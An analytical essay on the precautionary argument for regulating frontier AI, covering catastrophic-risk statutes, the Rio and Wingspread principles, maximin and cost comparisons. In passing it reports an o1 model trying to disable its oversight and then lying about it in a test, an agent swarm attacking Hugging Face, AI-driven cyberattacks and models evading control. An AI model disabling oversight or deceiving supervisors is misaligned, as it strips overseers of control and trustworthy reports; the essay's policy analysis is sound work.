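# Catastrophic-risk case studies in the argument for precautionary regulation of generative AI

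## Precaution, catastrophe and the kinds of case study

Generative AI is software that learns from large bodies of data to produce text, images, computer code or actions. It includes chatbots and agents, which are programs that use a large language model, a model that generates text, to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Since 2023 some researchers, campaigners and legislators have argued that governments should restrict the most capable of these systems before anyone has proved them dangerous. They take this principle, precaution, from environmental policy. Their evidence consists largely of case studies: scenarios, experiments, incidents and historical comparisons that they offer as signs that AI could cause a catastrophe. Opponents reply that this evidence is speculative and that advocates apply precaution selectively, demanding it for AI while ignoring comparable risks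 elsewhere or the harm that restrictions might do.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and most laws on catastrophic risk target these models. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same figure. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unless legislators change the threshold, many of those models will be far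 from the frontier.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or vast damage. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Advocates often slide from one to the other, yet the statutory thresholds sit a very long way below extinction. Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

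- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislators copied the definition almost word for word. Evidence that a model could help someone injure 51 people is therefore directly relevant to these laws, but hardly relevant to the risk of extinction.

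The definition makes an exception for information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from sources other than this general kind of AI model. Researchers would call this a concern with marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing tools and information make possible. They measure it partly through uplift, how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, usually the internet. The clause on evading control corresponds to the technical concept of misalignment, in which a model pursues ends or uses means that its developers or users did not intend.

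### Two versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A minister who wants to wait can still argue that the threat is not serious or that the proposed measure costs more than it is worth, and whoever proposes the measure still has to make the case for it.

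A strong version had already appeared in the United Nations' World Charter for Nature in 1982. The most often cited one dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners brought 32 scholars, scientists, treaty negotiators and activists to Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* drops two of the Rio conditions. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and does not require the measures to be cost-effective. The participants added that whoever proposes an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. The organisers justified this in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) by arguing that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit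 of the doubt, and that when damage follows, the victims must do the hard work of proving its cause.

The Rio and Wingspread versions of the precautionary principle differ on who must prove what. If a study of a frontier model is inconclusive, a legislator's case for a restriction is weaker under Rio, because she needs a credible threat to justify it. Under Wingspread, the restriction stands because the developer has not met the burden of proof. Much of the dispute over AI evidence is about which of these rules applies.

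The Wingspread participants assigned the burden of proof without setting a standard of proof. They did not specify whether a developer must show that a model will never contribute to harm or only that the harm will stay below some level, or how confident the developer must be. Nobody could show that a general-purpose tool will never contribute to harm. The participants did ask for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action, and a generous reader could take this to allow weighing benefits. There are also formal rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

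Advocates have extended the strong version to AI. In an August 2026 op-ed, *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, David Kyler, who directs an environmental group in Georgia, applies the Wingspread statement to generative AI. His quotation omits the word "fully" from the original, which covers cases in which cause and effect "are not fully established scientifically". Without that word, the statement also covers cases in which nothing about cause and effect has been established.

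### Rules from disclosure to a ban

Precautionary rules differ a good deal in the burden they impose if the feared danger never appears, and disclosure rules impose the least. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how they test for those capabilities and what they do about them. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model. Developers choose their own thresholds but must publish them and keep to them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. Staff of the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach".

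The rules on incident reporting are a little stricter. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers owners, addresses and contact persons, and a developer can file it without proving anything about safety, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. The Act reached its final form with an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

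Testing and audit rules require developers to look for danger and to let outsiders check. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), to reduce the risks they find and to report serious incidents. In Illinois, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the auditor's task as checking the developer's compliance with the Illinois Act and its internal controls. Such an audit does not establish that a model is safe, since the developer writes the framework that it must comply with. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an audit requirement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records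 votes on the Illinois bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it would bind, supported the bill.

Licensing moves the burden of proof to the developer, and the clearest example is a bill that failed. Hawaii Legislature's *Hawaii Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation Act* (2024), Senate Bill 2572, would have written the strong precautionary principle into state law by name. It defines the principle as requiring regulation whenever an activity creates a substantial possible risk, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative." Anyone deploying an AI product in Hawaii would first have had to submit "affirmative proof" of its safety to a new state office. The bill had no computing threshold, so it would have covered far more than frontier models. It was also loosely drafted. The heading of the key section refers to prior written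 approval, but the sentence beneath it requires only that developers submit their proof, and the amount of the fine is left blank.

*AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, published in Ronald Bailey's libertarian magazine *Reason*, attacked the bill, arguing that it would make developers prove their products could never harm anyone.

That goes further than the bill's text, under which the burden rises with the product's risk, but the bill leaves "safety" undefined. Douglas Murdock, the state's chief information officer, opposed the bill in *Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock* (2024). LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024) records that the committee deferred it on 15 February 2024, the day of the hearing. A nearly identical bill followed in January 2026, the Hawaii Legislature's *Hawaii Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation Act* (2026). It went to committee on 30 January,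 and Legilist's *SB 2923* (2026) lists no action after that.

A pause or ban is the strictest form of precautionary regulation. Kyler cites the best-known call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023 whose signatories wanted a six-month halt to developing the most powerful models so that researchers could assess the dangers.

| Form of rule | Example | Coverage | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
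| Disclosure | California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA; Goodwin |
| Incident reporting | New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| Testing | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | General-purpose models; the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Text of the Act |
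| Audit | Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits begin in 2028 | LegiScan; Skadden |
| Licensing | Hawaii SB 2572 and SB 2923 | Every AI product deployed in the state | Neither bill has become law | LegiScan; Legilist |
| Pause | Open letter of March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No government has imposed it | Kyler |

These laws about catastrophe contain very little evidence of it, and none of the passages described here names an incident or an experiment. The California legislature found that "there is concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, and named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It cited testimony at its own hearings and an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. New York's corresponding finding repeats the sentence but omits the list of dangers. The Illinois General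 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no findings and goes straight from its short title to its definitions. The recitals of the EU Act list risks such as easier access to weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. Hawaii's drafters relied on open letters from 2023.

A lack of evidence matters less for a disclosure law, because a duty to publish assessments and report incidents produces some of the evidence that the legislature lacked. The California findings refer to building an "evidence environment". A licensing law can't be defended this way, because it imposes its main burden before the evidence is available. Hawaii's drafters dealt with this problem by declaring speculative evidence sufficient.

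### Four kinds of case study

A scenario describes events that have not happened and traces the steps from present conditions to a catastrophe. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk is a set of very short scenarios. A good scenario lets readers check whether each step could follow from the one before and see where someone might intervene. Estimating its probability requires evidence from outside the scenario.

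In an experiment, researchers set the conditions and measure what happens. They might give novices a biology task with and without a model's help, or place a model in a simulated office and watch whether it deceives its supervisors. The result holds for that model under those conditions, and applying it outside the laboratory requires further argument.

Incidents have already affected real people or computer systems, so advocates who cite them do not have to argue that they could happen. But the main source on an incident is often the company whose model was involved, and when an incident fell far short of a catastrophe, it is unclear whether a larger one would follow the same course.

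People use historical comparisons for two separate purposes. Some want a reference class, a set of past events from which to estimate the probability of a new one. Others want a lesson about institutions. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois bill, was drawing a lesson when he compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. He told reporters from the Daily Herald and other outlets that governments had responded to all three with safeguards instead of bans. The California expert report also draws on history. Past cases include false alarms, in which warnings led to restriction but the danger later proved absent or minor, so an advocate who picks only disasters has decided the conclusion in advance.

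Expert statements are a different sort of evidence because they record what the signatories believe. The 2023 declaration, for example, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. How much weight it deserves depends on the signatories' reasons, which rest on scenarios, experiments, incidents and comparisons.

### An op-ed and its missing steps

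In April 2026, a project of the American magazine The Progressive produced an op-ed by a university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers, and Tribune News Service distributed it. The op-ed is a useful example because its whole argument fits on a page. After quoting the 2023 declaration, the student presents three cases. Anthropic had disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored cyber campaign in which AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In controlled demonstrations, AI tools had given non-experts step-by-step instructions for making biological weapons. In a test in late 2024, OpenAI's o1 model had tried to disable its oversight mechanism and then denied it 99 percent of the time. The student ends by demanding that the government be given legal authority, in advance, to shut down a dangerous AI system the moment a crisis begins.

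To get from the cases to the demand, a reader has to accept the following:

1. The accounts are accurate and complete. All three cases reach the op-ed second-hand, and Anthropic, the source for the cyber campaign, also made the model that the attackers used.
2. The AI made a difference. A share of the work is a measure of labour, and the attackers might have managed without the help. Instructions for a weapon amount to uplift only if the non-experts could not have found them elsewhere and could actually follow them.
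3. What a model does in a test, it would also do in ordinary use. This carries most of the weight in the o1 case.
4. Harms of this size lead on to far larger ones. The campaign was after data, and the other two cases were staged. The author bridges the gap with one sentence, that the risk of catastrophe grows as systems become more capable and autonomous.
5. Existing law cannot cope. Here the op-ed has its facts partly wrong. It calls SB 53 and the RAISE Act "proposed bills", when one was already in force and Hochul had signed the other. It also complains of California's 15-day reporting period without mentioning the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.
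6. A shutdown power would work. Officials would have to recognise the crisis, identify the system and have some means of stopping it. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model, an order to its developer will not switch off their copies.

The last step conflicts with the op-ed's own warning that an AI catastrophe "might not announce itself", because its author asks for a power that officials would use when the crisis begins. If the warning is right, that power may come too late. The argument then favours testing or licensing before release, which would require much better support for the earlier steps.

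Still, the demand is more modest than it sounds. A standby power restricts nobody until an official uses it, so its main drawback is the chance of abuse or a false alarm. A supporter of the Rio principle could accept it on fairly thin evidence if the threat is credible and the law clearly defines when the power can be used. She would not have to believe that catastrophe is likely or to shift the burden of proof.

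The author is also right that SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a model. The office receives reports, reviews them and may pass them on. But it would not have received a report on any of the three cases as the op-ed describes them, which is a better complaint against the statute than the one about fifteen days. Deception by a model counts as a critical safety incident only outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, which excludes the o1 test. The biology demonstrations harmed nobody, and a theft of data counts only if the damage passes the threshold for a catastrophe or another part of the definition applies.

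## The argument for restricting AI before the danger is proved

The student's op-ed is one instance of a more general argument. People who make it rarely set out their reasoning in full, but most of them rely on four premises:

1. AI could do catastrophic harm that nobody could undo.
2. Proof of the danger may come too late to act on.
3. The probability of the catastrophe is not negligible.
4. Restricting AI would cost less than the catastrophe.

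They conclude that governments should restrict AI now, without waiting for proof.

In September 2026, Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, warned that humanity was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. The same piece quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* argued that month that it is rational to slow down when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain.

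The comparison of costs gets much less attention, and it is usually stated wrongly. It should weigh the cost of a restriction against the harm that the restriction would prevent, which may be only a small part of the harm from the catastrophe. A restriction that prevents nothing wastes money, however terrible the catastrophe. The argument therefore also needs to show that the restriction would lower the probability of catastrophe enough to justify its cost.

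### The calls of 2026 to slow down

In 2026 the heads of companies that build frontier models made a version of this argument. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules on testing and auditing, and for government power to block or reverse the release of models that fall short (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic also said that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

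In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing AI progress itself, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the technology firm Hugging Face during a test. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is hundreds of times the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, but far short of human extinction.

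He proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He thinks even an extra year or two spent making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. But he thinks delay is worthwhile only if someone can use the time, and that a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger.

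Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with him. Their support invites suspicion. The Irish Times columnist notes that the companies may want relief from a ruinously expensive race, a cartel with captured regulators, or a way to head off outside regulation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. These motives are a reason to check the companies' claims independently, which the evaluators might help with, but they do not make the claims false.

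Some proposals go further. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a compulsory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 3 September that would permanently ban AI systems able to exceed human cognitive abilities and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up safeguards.

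In November 2026, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined legislation that includes audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He wrote that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, though never zero. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger TheZvi replied that Amodei has to believe this, since nothing else would justify building frontier models to set a good example. TheZvi considers even Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate.

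### A lower bar for larger harms

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and many people would put the probability far lower. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that a low probability does not justify ignoring the risk, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely disregard it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

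Price concludes that the two sides of the debate bear different burdens of proof. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms do roughly the reverse with suspected heart attacks, accepting many false positives to miss as few real cases as possible. Because human extinction is at stake, Price would demand a very strong case from anyone who wants to set the worry aside, including experts in the field.

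He offers a rough idea of how safe AI should be. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk that people might accept from a technology that threatens the species. The limit is crude because nothing in AI corresponds to a flight. It might apply to each new model, each year or the whole future of the technology, and those are very different requirements.

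Price's principle is about which risks editors, scientists and officials must take seriously, and it would justify paying for research and monitoring. Restriction needs further justification. The emergency room can tolerate false positives because another test costs little, but an expensive restriction on a harmless technology is a much worse mistake.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a precautionary principle limited to catastrophic harms, though he is better known for arguing that a general one forbids every option. Under his narrower principle, regulators should take precautions against catastrophic worst cases even when they cannot reliably judge the probabilities. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a very unlikely catastrophe can be. Politicians delay precautions when the costs come now and the benefits much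 later. And regulators facing uncertainty rather than known risk may have no probabilities to calculate with.

Sunstein still wants regulators to count the cost of a precaution and any new dangers it creates. He allows them to spend somewhat more on safety than the expected benefit, as a household does when it buys fire insurance that costs more, on average, than it pays out. His principle is therefore closer to Rio than to Wingspread, because it lowers the standard of evidence for catastrophes but still requires the measure to be worth having.

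### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, and a restriction would cost $1 trillion, including whatever benefits of AI people would forgo. The expected cost of the catastrophe is its probability multiplied by its size. If the restriction lowers that probability by some amount, which we can call d, it saves d × $1,000 trillion on average. It pays for itself when

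d × 1,000 > 1, that is, when d > 0.001.

To be worthwhile, the restriction has to cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Removing a hundredth of the risk is enough to break even if the probability starts at 10 percent, but even removing all of it would not be enough if the probability starts at 0.05 percent.

The example also shows that a risk can meet Price's bar without justifying restriction. At a probability of one in 10 million, the expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, which would pay for a respectable research programme but is one ten-thousandth of what the restriction costs.

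Sunstein's extra payment for safety would slightly lower the risk reduction needed to justify a given cost. A cut of 0.05 percentage points saves $0.5 trillion on average, so a planner who looks only at averages would refuse to spend $1 trillion on it, but one willing to pay extra for insurance might accept.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two costs, so the size of the feared harm matters a great deal. If that harm were the $1 billion of SB 53 instead of $1,000 trillion, a $1 trillion restriction would not be worth its cost even if it prevented a catastrophe that was otherwise certain. For a disclosure rule costing $1 million, the threshold would again be 0.1 percentage points. An advocate who uses evidence about billion-dollar harms to justify a costly restriction therefore needs to show either that there would be a great many such harms or that they lead to something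 worse.

On these figures the precautionary argument looks strong, even without a special rule for catastrophes. It still requires a probability, but a rough estimate is enough. Someone who is confident only that the restriction would cut the risk by between one and ten percentage points already has enough information to act.

### Maximin on the same figures

Many advocates doubt that anyone can supply even a rough probability of an AI catastrophe, and some turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that maximin is the right strategy for AI. He points out that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. In one survey he cites, a majority of AI experts put the chance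 of human extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or higher. Tokson regards this as a best guess, but one that policymakers should heed. He concludes that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, and that it is preferable to waiting for better estimates.

The trouble lies in the word "reduces". The table gives the result of each choice in the worked example, in trillions of dollars.

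| Choice | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous, restriction works | AI is dangerous, restriction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | −1 | −1 | −1,001 |

If the restriction might fail, its worst case is the catastrophe plus the cost of the restriction, a loss of $1,001 trillion. The worst case under permission is the catastrophe alone, a loss of $1,000 trillion. Maximin therefore favours permission, even if the restriction would cut the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to one in a million, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

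The result reverses only if the restriction is certain to work, which removes the last column. The worst case under restriction is then a loss of $1 trillion, so restriction is the maximin choice however unlikely the catastrophe was without it, and would remain so even at a cost of $999 trillion.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. The chemical would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, the lake should be left alone, because treating it could mean losing it anyway and harming the animals as well. Hansson accepts this and calls doing nothing the precautionary choice.

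Maximin could justify only a permanent, worldwide and fully effective ban. Tokson would not welcome that conclusion, since he praises SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed later that month, as a small step in the right direction. Nobody claimed that the bill, or any disclosure, audit or testing rule now in force, would reduce the risk of catastrophe to zero. A temporary pause would not do so either, because the catastrophe could follow when the pause ends. Even the Sanders–Casar ban would leave developers in other countries free to carry on.

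A defender might reply that the two worst cases are equally bad, because nobody would be left after an extinction to miss the $1 trillion. That is plausible, but comparing two equally bad cases gives no reason to restrict AI.

Two other rules support Tokson's argument better. Under minimax regret, the regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A government that permits AI could regret losing $999 trillion that a restriction would have saved, whereas one that restricts AI can regret at most the $1 trillion it spent. The rule therefore strongly favours restriction without needing probabilities, but unlike maximin, it needs numerical values for the outcomes.

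The other rule applies maximin's pessimism to the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes this as ambiguity-aversion: when nobody can give a sharp probability, the planner decides as if the unfavourable estimates were true. Suppose credible estimates of the catastrophe run from 0.01 percent to 10 percent, and the restriction would halve the risk in either case. At the low end, the restriction saves $0.05 trillion on average, which is less than it costs. At the high end, it saves $50 trillion. A planner who takes the high end seriously will restrict, and unlike maximin, this rule gives full credit for reducing the risk without eliminating it. She still needs a defensible range of probabilities, however, so the dispute about estimates remains.

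### Do people care little about what they would forgo?

Even where a restriction would remove the catastrophe, few philosophers accept maximin as a general rule. It would have people give up enormous gains to avoid a marginally worse outcome that is almost certain not to happen. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner confined the rule to a narrower set of cases, using criteria from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his four conditions:

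- nobody can know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or at best only very insecurely;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

It is easy to accept that nobody knows how likely the dangers of AI are, but that claim is in tension with the use of expert estimates. Tokson defends those estimates as informed guesses and also invokes maximin because nobody can quantify the risk. He can do both as long as the guesses are poor. If they are better, he has less reason to use maximin, which ignores likelihoods.

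Case studies are most directly relevant to the requirement that a threat be credible. An experiment or an incident can show that a harm is realistic without showing how probable it is, and for Gardiner that would be enough.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable. Harms at the lower statutory thresholds are less clearly so, since governments accept the risk of accidents that injure more than 50 people whenever they license an airline. Restriction may also lead to unacceptable outcomes. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. If he is right, restriction does not guarantee an acceptable outcome, and the maximin argument for it fails.

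The case for applying maximin to AI is weakest on forgone gains, because the rule assumes that people care little about gains above the present minimum. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his September essay mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. A patient in his father's position would not accept that assumption. Someone who expects AI to produce mainly advertising and homework would accept it more easily. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends partly on a forecast of benefits, which is about as uncertain as the forecast of harm.

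The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the requirement to be met when an outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. Extinction may well qualify, because it would also end the lives that the new medicines were meant to save. But people do not act as though even the smallest chance of such an outcome cancels every benefit, and Aldred's reading would be hard to apply without a firm view of which threats are credible.

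The length of the restriction also matters. People might care little about getting the benefits of AI two years late, but a two-year delay would not rule out the catastrophe. A permanent ban that worked everywhere would rule it out, but would also permanently give up the benefits. The mild restrictions that meet Gardiner's condition on forgone gains therefore fail maximin, because they leave the worst case in place. Someone can hold that a restriction passes both tests only if they think the benefits of AI are small or accept Aldred's reading.

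Precaution does not depend on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A captain who slows down in fog could still have a collision, and she may arrive late for nothing, but most people would call her careful. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, uses practices from navigation to argue that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution. For AI, an ordinary comparison of costs and probabilities, with some extra weight for the worst cases, supports more of the restrictions that governments have considered than maximin does.

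### Slower adoption while people learn

The worked example assumes that a government decides only once. In reality it can wait, learn more and decide again, which is a separate reason for going slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models this. Each sector of an economy can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back.

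Suppose the new technology suits every sector equally well. Write O for a sector's yearly output with the old technology and N for its output with the new one, and let the damage from a disaster be δ × N a year. A planner who cares only about averages should let the sector switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)].

The left side is the yearly gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly arrival rate if it is, and η is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector would lose, which is the old output plus the damage in excess of the new output. ρ is the discount rate, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

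The case for waiting depends entirely on irreversibility. If η is zero, the right side is zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better. When η is above zero, it is better to wait, because each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming, which lowers μ.

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial probability that a disaster will happen at 20 percent, the expected wait, if it does, at 20 years, the chance of being stuck with the new technology at one half, and the damage at one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60.

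Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and that when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of it. Solving their condition for the least dangerous sectors shows that the faster-growing technology starts spreading sooner, after about nine years compared with about eighteen for the slower one, but the most dangerous sectors then wait longer.

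The model makes a weaker case for a pause than campaigners might hope. It concerns the use of AI in different sectors, and the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. It supports taxing AI use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks smaller, but neither policy limits the training of frontier models. Damages are also modelled as multiples of a sector's output, and the authors acknowledge that their way of adding damages to output may not suit existential risk. They call the work a first attempt and ask readers to treat its conclusions with caution.

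The paper's model also offers little support for a brief delay. On its figures, two years without a disaster lower the estimated probability of one from 20 percent to about 18.4 percent. Amodei's extra year or two would be nearly useless if people only waited. His case depends on researchers using the time to make AI models safer, which the paper's model leaves out.

A further assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators instead discover harms mainly through real use, faster adoption is generally better, because problems surface sooner and regulators can react to them. This is persuasive for harms like those from biased hiring software, but much less so for irreversible harms, which regulators may discover only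 when the damage happens.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. Their regulator does not know what a company has privately learned or how far its interests depart from the public's. They prove that she gets the best guarantee by capping how fast the company may scale up and raising the cap as evidence comes in. If the company chooses to stay below the cap, it does so because it sees value in waiting, and the public also gains from that caution. The worst case in their theorem is the worst combination of the company's knowledge and motives. The regulator still averages over good and bad outcomes for the technology, so she needs probabilities, and reducing a risk has value even if it does not eliminate it.

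Slowing down can also add to the danger. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates the risk of taking each step up in capability from the risk that builds up every month while a dangerous model is in use. Slower research doesn't change the risk of each step, but it lengthens the exposure between steps. It helps overall only if safety knowledge grows quickly enough in the meantime.

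In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that moves computing power from customers to safety research, without delaying any new capability, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. The starting probabilities are assumptions rather than estimates. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. This small benefit is a serious argument against slowing research, but the result changes when a laboratory devotes more of its computing power to research. Gan cites one company's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing went to purposes other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking computing power from capability research, and so slowing it, is the cheaper way to fund safety.

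## The objection that the risk estimates are speculation

Gan's scenario and the worked example both use assumed probabilities. A government that wants to restrict AI needs figures it can defend. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can supply them. They object to governments acting on forecasts of the risk, but not to academics or companies making them.

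Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a government should not limit people's freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Someone can tip a horse for the Kentucky Derby without giving a reason, but a minister who acts on a forecast must give one, and she depends on the forecaster to provide it. She needs a stronger reason when a policy imposes large burdens that fall mostly on a few people. Their example is a limit on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and researchers who benefit from such models would have to give them up because of a danger that may never appear.

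### Three routes to a probability

A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, by working it out from a theory, or by asking people to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the past records of a reference class, such as other drivers in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20 percent. In geopolitics the choice matters more. A Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these shows how likely someone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control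 of it, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can extend the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No such model exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. The approach also leaves out loss of control.

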